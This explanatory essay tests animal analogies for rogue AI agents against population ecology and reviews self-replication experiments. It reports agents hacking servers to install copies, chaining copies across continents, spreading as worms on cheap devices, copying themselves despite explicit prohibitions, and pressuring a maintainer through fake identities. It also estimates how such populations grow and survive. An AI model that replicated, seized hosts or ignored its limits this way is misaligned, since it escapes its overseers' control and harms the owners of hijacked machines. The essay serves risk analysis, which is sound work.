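# Where animal analogies for rogue AI agents fail: instant copying, planning and the lack of metabolic limits

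## What does it mean to call an AI agent feral or invasive?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world and keeps running outside any person's effective control. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can run programs, use websites, send messages and spend money to complete a task. Writers on AI risk often explain the danger by comparing it to animals. They write of AI "going feral", of invasive species and, in one law review article, of pythons in the Florida Everglades. Wildlife managers know a good deal about how released animals spread, what stops them and how to remove them, and a reader who accepts the comparison is likely to assume that the same lessons apply to AI.

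The definition doesn't specify how the agent came to be uncontrolled or how its running costs are paid. Someone may have released it on purpose, its owner may have lost interest in it, or it may have escaped from a test environment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a related kind of agent, a persistent AI system that earns enough to pay for its own computing, storage and outside services. Such an agent isn't necessarily rogue, because its owner may still be able to switch it off. A rogue agent may also run for a while on somebody else's account. The usual policy term, "loss of control", is broader. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, explains it as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control.

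Autonomous replication is a separate concept, in which an AI agent sets up another working copy of itself on another machine without human help. In 2023 the evaluation group METR introduced a wider term, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also covers managing resources, evading shutdown and adapting to new problems, according to METR's own account as reproduced by Longterm Wiki. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires the replica to be complete and functional, so a file stored on a disk does not count. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model, installing it on new machines, obtaining the money or computing power to run it, and keeping control of those machines. One of its tasks checks whether the new copy can make a further copy, just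 as organisms must produce fertile offspring to found a population.

### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of model weights, agent files and a host. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as a file. Among the models that Liu and colleagues tested, those with weights anyone can download had between 27 billion and 1 trillion numbers, which take up 54 gigabytes to 2 terabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per number. The agent files are small text files of instructions and memory that distinguish one agent from others using the same model. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes one such file in OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. The file, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality, values and manner of communicating, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. The host is the machine on which the agent runs. Bau Lab used rented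 virtual machines, which can be set up with a single command.

Many agents keep their text files on one machine and send each request over the internet to a model that a company runs elsewhere. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that today's leading models would find it quite difficult to smuggle out their own weights, whereas an agent of the OpenClaw type needs to copy only a few text files, though it then depends more on outside resources. For an agent, unlike an animal, "copying itself" can therefore mean either moving terabytes to a powerful machine, after which the copy needs no outside model, or moving a few pages of text, after which it does.

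Calling AI agents feral or invasive also raises the question of what to count as a member of the population. The sensible unit is one running copy on one host. A thousand running agents that share one company's model therefore count as a thousand members. Idle agent files don't count, though they may matter later, as buried seeds do to someone clearing weeds.

### Feral animals, invasive species and pythons

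The most careful version of the comparison is in *The Selfish Machine?*, where the philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. They apply the criterion that biologists most often use, by which a population is domesticated if people decide which of its members breed. Animals that escape and regain their reproductive autonomy "go feral". House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. They would go feral if they began copying themselves without human supervision, "in the manner of computer viruses".

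Boudry and Friederich add two qualifications that users of the metaphor tend to leave out. First, domesticated things can still be dangerous, since people breed some dogs to attack and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Second, capable agents that escape human control might plan their own alterations, so the changes in them need not all come from blind evolution.

Not all biologists accept the criterion. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from more kinds of interaction than the idea of human control allows, and that no existing definition reliably distinguishes domestic populations from others. This is a problem for the history of the dog, but it matters less for AI agents, because there is a fact about whether anyone can stop a program from copying itself, however dogs came to be domesticated.

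"Feral" also differs from "wild". Feral animals descend from animals whose breeding humans controlled, but now breed without that control. A reader's comment beneath Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* contrasts wolves, which people never bred, with feral dogs, whose ancestors people bred and which still wag their tails. AI could become feral but never wild, because every AI agent goes back to something that people built.

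An invasive species is one that people have carried outside its native range, where it spreads and does harm. Unlike a feral animal, it needs no domestic ancestor. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The phrase "invasive species" reached the AI debate largely through the press. TechRadar used it in the headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, but the article compares AI to antibiotic-resistant bacteria and pesticide-resistant pests. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes the same comparison.

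The headline changed the argument from resistance to invasion. Resistance requires descendants that differ from their ancestors, and Boudry and the three scientists still disagree, most recently in the scientists' *Reply to Boudry* (2026), about how close AI is to evolving in the wild. Invasion requires no evolution, because a newcomer that finds food, mild weather and few enemies can multiply as it is.

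*Python Hunting*, by the lawyers Stone and Stone, is the fullest treatment of AI as an invader. It compares abandoned machines under AI control, such as driverless taxis, delivery robots and military equipment, to the Burmese pythons of the Everglades. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes, which met few predators and plenty of prey. Raccoon and opossum numbers have since fallen by 99 per cent, according to a study that Stone and Stone quote. They stress that whoever releases the first animal may foresee no trouble, because a single animal is unlikely to find a mate and may soon starve. By the time the harm is plain, there may be nobody to sue. Their proposals for abandoned AI follow the Florida model, with licences for makers and owners, tags on individual machines, kill switches and bounties.

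The comparison works well for release but much less well for multiplication, which is how some discarded pets became an ecological disaster. A delivery robot has one body. Stone and Stone imagine machines that "reproduce" by manufacturing other machines, but an abandoned taxi does not make more taxis, and the number of abandoned taxis grows only when someone abandons another one. Software that can install itself on a new host is closer to the python in this respect than the robots are.

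### The arithmetic of populations

Population ecology begins with bookkeeping. Over a short period,

change in numbers = (additions − losses) × N,

where N is the present size of the population, and additions and losses are rates per member. The difference between the two rates is the growth rate, r. While r stays constant and above zero, the population grows by the same proportion in every period, and its doubling time is 0.69 divided by r (0.69 being the natural logarithm of 2).

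Suppose an island has 100 feral goats, and in one year 40 kids are born and 20 goats die. Additions are 0.4 per goat per year and losses are 0.2, so r is 0.2 a year and the herd doubles in about three and a half years. Yearly counts would be 100, 120, 144, 173 and 207, which puts the doubling time nearer four years. The formula gives a shorter time because it assumes that births and deaths happen continuously. To hold the herd level, hunters must take 20 goats in the first year beyond those that die anyway. If they take 30, and the same share of the herd each year after that, r becomes −0.1 and the herd halves in about seven years.

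The same calculation works for any population that gains and loses members. If 100 copies of an agent set up 40 more in a day, while the hosts' owners delete 20, then r is 0.2 a day and the population doubles in about three and a half days. The growth rate depends heavily on the generation time, the average time from a parent's birth to the birth of its offspring. If two successors replace each member, the population doubles every generation, whether a generation lasts three years or an hour. Losses can differ too. Stone and Stone observe that robots, like old clocks that outlive their owners, may not die of natural causes. Old age guarantees some losses in an animal population even without hunting, but software need not have any such minimum.

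No population doubles for ever. The carrying capacity, K, is the population size at which limited resources bring growth to zero. In the simplest model, which ecologists call logistic growth, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room that remains:

growth rate at size N = r × (1 − N/K).

Suppose the goats' growth rate of 0.2 a year is the rate on a nearly empty island, and the island can feed 1,000 goats. A herd of 100 then grows at 0.18 a year, a herd of 500 at 0.1, and a herd of 1,000 not at all. The herd adds the most animals per year, about 50, when it reaches 500, so a population can look harmless for a long time and then seem to surge even though its members behave as before.

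### What the comparison leads people to expect

When people call an AI agent feral or invasive, they bring in expectations from animal biology. Facts about goats or agents enter the equations only through the values of the growth rate r and the carrying capacity K, and through whatever makes those values change.

| Expectation | What produces it in animals |
|---|---|
| Growth is slow at first | Young animals take months or years to mature, and mothers bear a limited number at a time |
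| Small groups often fail | Mates are hard to find, relatives inbreed, and a few unlucky deaths can finish off the founders |
| Food and territory cap numbers | Every animal must eat and needs space, so births fall and deaths rise as an area fills up |
| The target does not understand the campaign against it | An animal may learn to avoid a trap, but it cannot find out the trapper's plan |
| Fences and early removal work | Animals cross ground at a limited speed, so a barrier can hold them and a new group stays in one area for a time |
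| Populations decline when conditions worsen | Hunger, cold and disease kill animals and interrupt breeding, with no human action |

An expectation about animals applies to AI agents only if the mechanism behind it has a counterpart in software, not merely because the outcomes look similar. Stone and Stone's remark about the lone python involves two mechanisms. The snake may fail to find a mate, which is no reason for optimism about a program that copies itself. The snake may also starve. This may have a counterpart, since a program needs a machine and electricity, and somebody has to pay for both. How much this limits the program depends on how scarce they are.

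An expectation based on animals will sometimes hold for software because of a mechanism that animals lack. In that case, we can't use the animal evidence to judge how strong the effect is or what would remove it. For example, a manager who knows that a fence held goats still doesn't know what an agent would need to get past a network filter.

### Does the language smuggle in a mind?

Some critics would reject the comparison outright. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, a column in *Fortune*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who holds that talk of "going rogue" "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Of one case involving Anthropic's models, Seth said that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed argues that words such as "rogue" and "escape" suit the companies, because a public that believes agents act on their own is less likely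 to hold the people who built them responsible. The AI researcher Kate Crawford calls the result "accountability laundering", because the designer, deployer, business customer and user can each blame another. The same dispute arose when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Haggstrom notes in *Going rogue* that one headline denied that the models had gone "rogue" at all.

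Seth's description does not fit every case. Ahmed's own column reports that an agent under test invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. AISI, which disclosed the episode, said that this kind of behaviour had appeared without specific prompting. The point about responsibility is harder to answer, and the word "rogue" does suggest a rebel. As defined above, though, it describes a relation between a program and the people around it, none of whom can effectively stop it. A badly written script that its owner has forgotten could qualify if it acts, keeps running and nobody can turn it off.

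Measuring the growth of a population of AI agents requires no assumptions about what the agents want. It requires only the number of running copies, the rate at which new ones appear and the rate at which people delete them. Computer viruses, which Boudry and Friederich use as their model of the feral state, have a growth rate and a doubling time, though nobody thinks they want to be free. Harm doesn't require much of a mind either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

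Comparing AI agents to animals does not have to excuse the people responsible for them. Florida law forbids releasing a non-native animal without a permit, and the state licenses the import, possession and breeding of certain exotic species, because people brought the pythons to the Everglades. *Python Hunting* is most open to Seth's complaint where Stone and Stone wonder whether AI systems might become conscious and whether the law should then require humane ways of ending them. Their case for licences and tags does not depend on those passages. Counting is enough to test every expectation the comparison raises except the one that the target will not understand it is being hunted. That one can be tested by observing behaviour, such as whether an agent reads its pursuers' messages and moves before they arrive.

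## How fast can a population grow when its members copy themselves?

Newly released animals multiply slowly at first because their young take time to become parents. A new copy of an AI agent can start work within minutes of launch and can copy itself again as soon as it has another machine. The population's growth rate therefore depends mostly on how quickly agents obtain machines. Experiments since late 2024 give some idea of how long the other steps take, though the experimenters nearly always provided the machines.

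### Why animals cannot breed faster

A mammal can't skip pregnancy or growing up, however much food it has. A cow carries her calf for about nine months, usually bears only one, and is about two years old at her first calving. A brown rat is pregnant for about three weeks and bears around eight young, which can breed at two or three months. Ecologists combine such facts in an approximate formula:

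r ≈ ln(R) / T,

where T is the generation time, ln is the natural logarithm, and R is the average number of daughters that a newborn female will bear in her lifetime, allowing for the females that die young.

A mammal with an R of 4 and a generation time of one year has a growth rate of 1.39 a year, so its population doubles in six months. Doubling the litter size would raise R to 8 and cut the doubling time to four months, while halving the generation time instead would cut it to three. Whenever R is above 2, halving the generation time increases growth more than doubling the litter size does, which is why pregnancy and childhood slow animal population growth so much.

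The ecologist Tom Fenchel collected measured growth rates in *Intrinsic rate of natural increase* (1974). Converted into doubling times, they range from 17 minutes for the gut bacterium E. coli to 6.9 days for a flour beetle, 47 days for the brown rat and 1.9 years for domestic cattle. Wild populations rarely sustain these rates, which assume good conditions. Fenchel also found that growth rates vary roughly inversely with the quarter power of body mass. Among mammals, a species 10,000 times as heavy as another should multiply about a tenth as fast.

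### The four steps of an agent's generation

To reproduce, an agent needs to copy its files, obtain a host, start the copy there and check that the copy works. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example, in which a user called Alice asks her OpenClaw agent to put a copy of itself on a cloud company's servers. While Alice sleeps, the agent rents a virtual server on her account, installs the OpenClaw program, sends over its own text files and starts the second agent.

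Copying time is the size of the files divided by the speed of the connection. The essay puts an OpenClaw agent's own text files at about 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits. A slow home connection that uploads 10 million bits a second sends them in 0.04 seconds, but model weights take far longer.

| Files | Size | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent files | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |
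| Agent files with a long history | 1 MB | 0.8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| Weights of a model with 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 12 hours | 7 minutes |
| Weights of a model with 500 billion parameters | 1 TB | 9 days | 2.2 hours |

The bottom row matters less than it seems to, because the parent doesn't have to send the weights itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave agents the task of copying a model onto a second server. In some runs the agent noticed that the model was available from a public website and downloaded it from there, although nobody had suggested this. A parent on a slow connection can therefore copy an open-weight model quickly if the new server has a fast connection.

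*Personality Self-Replicators* warns about the kind of agent in the top row. It predicts that these agents will appear sooner than agents that carry their own weights, but will do less damage. The essay compares them to computer viruses and predicts cryptocurrency scams, phishing and spam rather than a threat to civilisation. It credits AISI's RepliBench with describing the danger first.

These agents lack somewhere to run and an account with a model provider. The essay suggests they could get these through free hosting services, or through users who leave a credit card number or a logged-in payment account within reach. After that, the agents have to earn money or find someone to pay.

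A copy starts out as an adult, with all its parent's skills, because it has the same weights or calls the same model. The memory files also pass on what the parent has learned, whereas a young rat has to find out for itself where the food is. A copy may even do better than its parent. In tests that Anthropic published in October 2026, a small model tried to get AI software running on unfamiliar devices and left notes for later copies of itself. Its success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

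### The fastest worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help, and the Slammer worm of January 2003 is the standard example of how fast software can spread. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within three minutes, the worm was sending out copies so fast that it clogged the networks it travelled on, which slowed its growth. Within ten minutes, it had reached more than 90 per cent of the machines it could infect, at least 75,000 in all. A goat population on an island takes decades to go through the same logistic curve.

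Slammer was 376 bytes long and travelled in a single packet of data. Any machine with the flaw it exploited could run it immediately. Model weights of 54 gigabytes are more than 100 million times as large. Transferring them takes seven minutes even on a fast connection, long enough for Slammer to double fifty times, and running them requires a machine with tens of gigabytes of fast memory. Few of the computers that Slammer infected could have run such a model. An agent that copies only its text files avoids the long transfer, but it still has to wait for a model's answer at every step.

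The Slammer worm could use only machines with one particular flaw, so it ran out of them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on eight of the nine types of hardware tried. An agent that can adapt in this way would spread more slowly than Slammer but could spread to more kinds of machine.

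### Copying when somebody else supplies the host

The earliest experiments left out the slowest step, because the agents did not have to find or pay for the separate file system on which their copies ran. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models to copy themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the work, reports that Llama 3.1 70B produced a running copy in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen 2.5 72B in 90 per cent. The commentary also identifies statistical gaps in the work. The Fudan group later tested 32 AI systems, and 11 succeeded, including one whose model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer.

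These agents had been told to copy themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would do so without being told to. They put 21 models in charge of an online service on a cluster of machines and gave each model ten trials. One task was to keep the service's response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. Running more copies of the service would help, and the agent could create them with a standard command.

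Nearly every model made copies, but they differed in when they stopped. Qwen 2.5 72B made more than the task required in all ten trials, for a total of 66. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 and never exceeded the requirement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents show a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication" under operational pressure. "Uncontrolled" seems too strong for this task, since adding copies was the right response and whoever ran the cluster could have deleted the extra ones. The results were more worrying in a variation where the instructions forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20 per cent of those trials instead of 90, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped altogether, but Qwen3-32B still made copies in 90 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in all of them.

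The cluster also shows how available hosts shorten the generation time. When an agent has machines available and a command to fill them, it can go from one copy to seven in a single step. The main difficulty is getting access to the machines and the command.

### Copying when the agent has to take the host

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, required the agent to break into the server where the copy would run. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33 per cent) and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47 (19 per cent).

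Both figures leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate falls to 7 per cent if refusals count as failures. A refusal slows population growth just as a technical failure does, until somebody trains the model not to refuse.

Air and colleagues also tested leading closed models. Because these agents could not access their own weights, the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. These rates measure skill at installing a model on somebody else's server rather than self-replication, because no run created a new copy of Claude.

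The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target server in 64 per cent of runs, but the helper agent it started found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26 per cent of runs. Hosts would probably be harder to take over outside the experiment, because the experimenters gave every target a single, simple weakness, no defences and the powerful graphics processors that the model needed. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, reports a security expert's objection that these environments were much too soft. An agent at large would first have to find a machine with such processors, and owners tend to guard them because they are worth thousands of dollars.

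Zhou and Freeman, the two Anthropic researchers, asked whether a population could do without expensive machines. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about seven hours. Cheap hosts are easier to find, but the agent's own reasoning becomes a slow step on them.

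In another test, Zhou and Freeman set up a closed network of eight simulated Android devices and infected one with a worm directed by an AI model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed every step. Its worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Smaller models could do individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

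The test has two large limits, which Anthropic states in its report, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, so the success rate is an upper bound on what would happen outside the simulation. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were too small for it, and a different model with 8 billion parameters spread from device to device.

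Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, concluded that the experiment showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right that it showed no self-replication if the term means that the model doing the copying also copies itself. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread. His complaint that the researchers told the programs to spread is weaker, because a criminal could give the same instruction and the population would grow just as fast as if the agents had started copying on their own.

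### From a copy to a chain to a population

An agent that copies itself can start a chain, in which each copy makes another. Air and colleagues tested this with four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server and then left it alone. The agent installed itself on the American server and started the new copy, which did the same on the Finnish server, and that copy did the same on the Indian one. The third copy was running in India 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start, when the experimenters stopped the test.

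That is 54 minutes per copy, but population growth also depends on how many copies keep reproducing. If only the newest copy reproduces, forming a chain, there are eleven agents after ten rounds, compared with 1,024 if every copy keeps reproducing. GLM-5.2's trials, which went from one device to eight, amount to three doublings at most.

Chains of copies also break easily. In one version of the experiment, each copy had to launch the next attack itself, and the larger Qwen model produced a working copy in only 2 of 32 runs. In another version, the experimenters saved each new copy and restarted it against a fresh target. The success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first server to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The servers had different weaknesses, so the drop may reflect harder targets rather than worse copies.

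RepliBench doesn't measure how likely a whole chain is to succeed either, because it tests the parts of replication separately. UK AISI explains that a model that fails some of the parts probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all may still fail to put them together. If four independent steps each work 80 per cent of the time, all four work in only about 41 per cent of attempts.

These results give a rough growth rate under some assumptions. Suppose each attempt takes 54 minutes, as in the four-server chain, and one in three succeeds, as in the single-copy tests. Each agent then needs about 2.7 hours per copy on average. If every agent keeps copying itself and nobody deletes any, the population doubles about every three hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on cheap devices to have "a doubling time of days". The table uses one doubling a week as a slow version of their estimate.

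| Population | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, before it saturated | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| E. coli | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Agents that double every three hours | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| Flour beetle | 6.9 days | 69 days |
| Agents that double every week | 7 days | 70 days |
| Brown rat | 47 days | 15 months |
| Cattle | 1.9 years | 19 years |

All the figures for agents fall within the range of living things. A population that doubles every week grows about as fast as flour beetles, and one that doubles every three hours grows more slowly than bacteria in a warm broth. The comparison fails for the animals people usually have in mind. Someone who surveys an island's goats once a year will find the herd a little larger each time, but agents that double weekly would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

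Three hours is close to the best case for the agents, because it assumes that the next host is always waiting. In the four-server chain, the experimenters had pointed each server at the next one in advance. If an agent instead needed a week to find a machine that was both powerful enough and poorly protected, eliminating the remaining 54 minutes would shorten the generation by only about half of one per cent. Faster connections and smaller files would therefore make little difference. A cheaper or more common kind of host would help a great deal, which is why the TV boxes are interesting even though they are slow.

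Nobody was looking for the copies or wiping the servers in these experiments, so the results give a birth rate but no death rate. A population sustains itself only if each copy makes, on average, at least one working successor before somebody removes it. At 54 minutes an attempt, an agent that succeeds one time in three needs about three hours on its host to replace itself. One that succeeds in 6 per cent of attempts needs about 15 hours. Nobody has tested whether owners would notice an AI agent within that time, and detection times will differ between a server in a company with a good security team and a TV box in a spare bedroom.

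### The forecast of 100,000 rogue agents

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, one writer's 2025 scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, has the first self-replicating rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after a company releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Many start with money and instructions from the people who release them. In the scenario, about 100,000 are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027.

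The growth rate in the scenario is not absurd. Growing from one agent to 100,000 in 20 weeks takes between 16 and 17 doublings, or one every eight or nine days. If people had deliberately released a thousand agents at the start, one doubling every three weeks would have been enough. Both rates are slower than the Palisade results would allow with unlimited hosts, which is one doubling about every three hours. Growth in the scenario also slows later, and the population reaches only 1.7 million by mid-2027.

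November 2026 has now passed, and the incidents that became public look quite different. In July, Anthropic said that its models had broken out of isolated test environments and hacked three organisations (Good Morning America, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own*, 2026). The company had eased its usual safeguards for the tests, and the report mentions no self-copying. In a podcast episode on the work of the evaluation group METR, Wiblin says models can run small rogue deployments inside AI companies but are "comically bad" at some parts of the job. In mid-October, Zhou and Freeman still wrote that small self-replicating models might be possible soon.

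The scenario's forecast was almost certainly too early. Its agents run scams and attack power grids, and by November governments have set up teams to hunt them. It is hard to see how 100,000 such agents could have gone unnoticed. A lack of reports can't rule out a few quiet agents, though. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that a quiet agent would look like any other web application that sends requests to a model, and nobody has a reason to investigate one that pays its bills and harms no one.

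The scenario was more accurate about what models would be able to do. By May 2026, an open-weight model could copy itself from server to server on three continents, as long as the servers were easy to get into and had the right hardware. The scenario went further and assumed that agents would keep finding and paying for new hosts faster than people could shut the old ones down.

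## Can a small founding group die out, as small animal introductions do?

A few early losses can wipe out a small population even when its members reproduce faster, on average, than they die. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* reports that most populations people introduce to a new area disappear within a few generations, with success rates of 10 per cent for invasive weeds and up to 30 per cent for planned releases by conservationists and pest controllers. People who plan a release choose a place where the species ought to do well, so poor habitat can't explain all the failures.

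A rogue AI agent avoids some of the causes that make small animal introductions die out. It needs no mate and doesn't suffer from inbreeding, so one copy can found a population. That copy can still be lost by chance, and copies that depend on the same company can all stop at once. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, argue that agents that work together may also need a minimum number before their population grows.

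### Why small groups of animals fail

Suppose five goats reach an island. Two may fall off a cliff in the first month, and all the kids born in the first season may be male. A herd of 500 has the same kinds of accidents, but they largely average out. A hard winter or a fire is a separate danger because it can kill every goat in a small herd that lives in one valley.

Animals also have to find each other to breed. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* notes that timing matters as well as distance, because mates must meet during a limited period of sexual receptivity. If trappers thin out a population enough, too few animals may meet in time, and the population can go extinct without further trapping.

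Inbreeding takes longer to do harm. Relatives tend to carry the same harmful gene variants, and young that inherit a variant from both parents may be weak or infertile. The population then shrinks further, which leaves even fewer unrelated mates. *Genetic diversity of a successful colonizer*, a study of bush-crickets, calls this kind of decline an "extinction vortex". In the first few generations, bad luck may matter more than inbreeding. *Temporal autocorrelation in host density increases establishment success of parasitoids* reports an experiment in which failure to colonise depended strongly on the number of founding females but little on their genetic strain.

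An Allee effect occurs when members of a small population survive or reproduce less well because there are few of them. It is named after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in water containing silver survived longer in a group than alone. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* distinguishes weak Allee effects, which slow the growth of a small population, from strong ones, which make it shrink. A strong effect creates a threshold size above which the population grows and below which it declines toward extinction, even in good habitat.

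The Allee effect can also slow an invasion already under way. As *The spread of non‐native species* explains, animals that travel far ahead of the rest may find plenty of food and still die out because so few of them arrived. How often this happens in nature is uncertain. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* describes Allee effects as very poorly documented, mainly because animals are hard to find where there are few of them.

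### How much extra founders help

Biologists call the total number of individuals that people release in a place "propagule pressure", which depends on the size and number of releases. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies and found that higher propagule pressure generally made establishment more likely. In 11 of these studies, experimenters had started populations with different numbers of founders and published the raw results. Across these 11 studies, each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11. If groups of 10 succeeded 20 per cent of the time, for example, groups of 100 would succeed about 73 per cent of the time. The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100.

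The historical record is less clear. In *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, Moulton and Cropper (2019) examined 832 bird introductions and found success rates of 28 per cent for groups of 2 to 10 birds and 34 per cent for groups of 11 to 100. They also argued that people often released game birds into already established populations to please hunters. These extra releases make successful introductions look larger than they needed to be.

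Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed the same data and found a clear effect of founder numbers. In reply to the objection about game birds, they said that the effect also appears when people release all the birds at once. Their statistical case is stronger, and 48 per cent of introductions of more than 100 birds succeeded. But the advantage of larger groups is much smaller than in the experiments. After allowing for the type of bird and the location, their estimate implies that releasing ten times as many birds multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6. They also accept that many introductions failed because the place was unsuitable, in which case a larger group would not have helped.

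Several small releases can work better than one large one. Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, put 20 flour beetles into each of many new habitats, either all at once or over two, four or five generations. Populations were generally more likely to establish when the beetles arrived in more, smaller groups, because later arrivals could rescue or restart a failing population. Females from the source population had already mated, which removed one of the usual handicaps of a small group. In earlier simulations that Koontz and colleagues review, a few large releases worked better with an Allee effect, and many small ones worked better without one.

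### The chance of dying out through bad luck

The simplest model of a small population leaves out mates, inbreeding and scarcity. Each member adds new members at a constant average rate and disappears at another constant average rate, independently of the rest. Tavaré (2025), in *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics*, gives the chance that such a population eventually dies out:

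chance of extinction = (loss rate ÷ addition rate)^(number of founders).

The formula applies when the addition rate is higher than the loss rate. Otherwise the group is certain to die out eventually, however many founders it has.

Suppose each running copy of an agent sets up 0.3 new copies a day on average, and hosts' owners delete 0.2 copies a day for each one running. The growth rate is then 0.1 a day, and the expected population doubles every week. For a lone founder, there is a 40 per cent chance that a deletion comes before the first new copy. If the new copy comes first, there are two separate lines of descent, and both must die out for the population to disappear. Writing e for the chance that a single line dies out gives

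e = 0.4 + 0.6 × e².

The solution below 1 is e = 2/3, which is also 0.2 ÷ 0.3. A single founder's line therefore dies out about 67 per cent of the time, even though the population grows on average. With ten founders, all ten lines must die out, and the chance of that is (2/3)^10, or about 2 per cent.

A population is most likely to die out at the start, when it has few copies. One that has grown from one copy to ten has the same risk of dying out as one that began with ten. Starting with more founders therefore helps because the population skips its riskiest period.

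### One copy can found a population

An AI agent can copy itself without a mate, so a shortage of mates or a skewed sex ratio can't cause a small founding group to die out. Exact copying also has no equivalent of inbreeding, because a copied file doesn't combine harmful variants from two related parents.

A small founding group of agents can still die out through bad luck. For copies of an agent, the ratio in the formula is the average time an agent takes to make a working copy divided by the average time before somebody removes it. Judging by the Palisade Research tests, an agent takes about 2.7 hours to make a working copy when the next host is ready. If owners took a day on average to remove a copy, a lone founder's line would die out about 11 per cent of the time. If they took four hours, it would die out about 68 per cent of the time.

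Someone who keeps the agent's files can also start the same agent again within minutes if it is lost, whereas conservationists who lose a group of rare birds have to breed or catch more. Under the formula, ten single releases made one after another are as likely to all fail as ten founders released together, with a chance of about 2 per cent in the example.

Some animals don't need mates either, so the contrast holds only for animals that reproduce sexually. Marbled crayfish are all female, and their eggs develop without fertilisation. The species first appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995. Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues (2021) report in *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* that biologists generally assume all the wild populations descend from one animal. The team compared crayfish from ten European populations with the oldest known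 aquarium line and found differences at only about 6,000 positions in a genome of roughly 3.5 billion.

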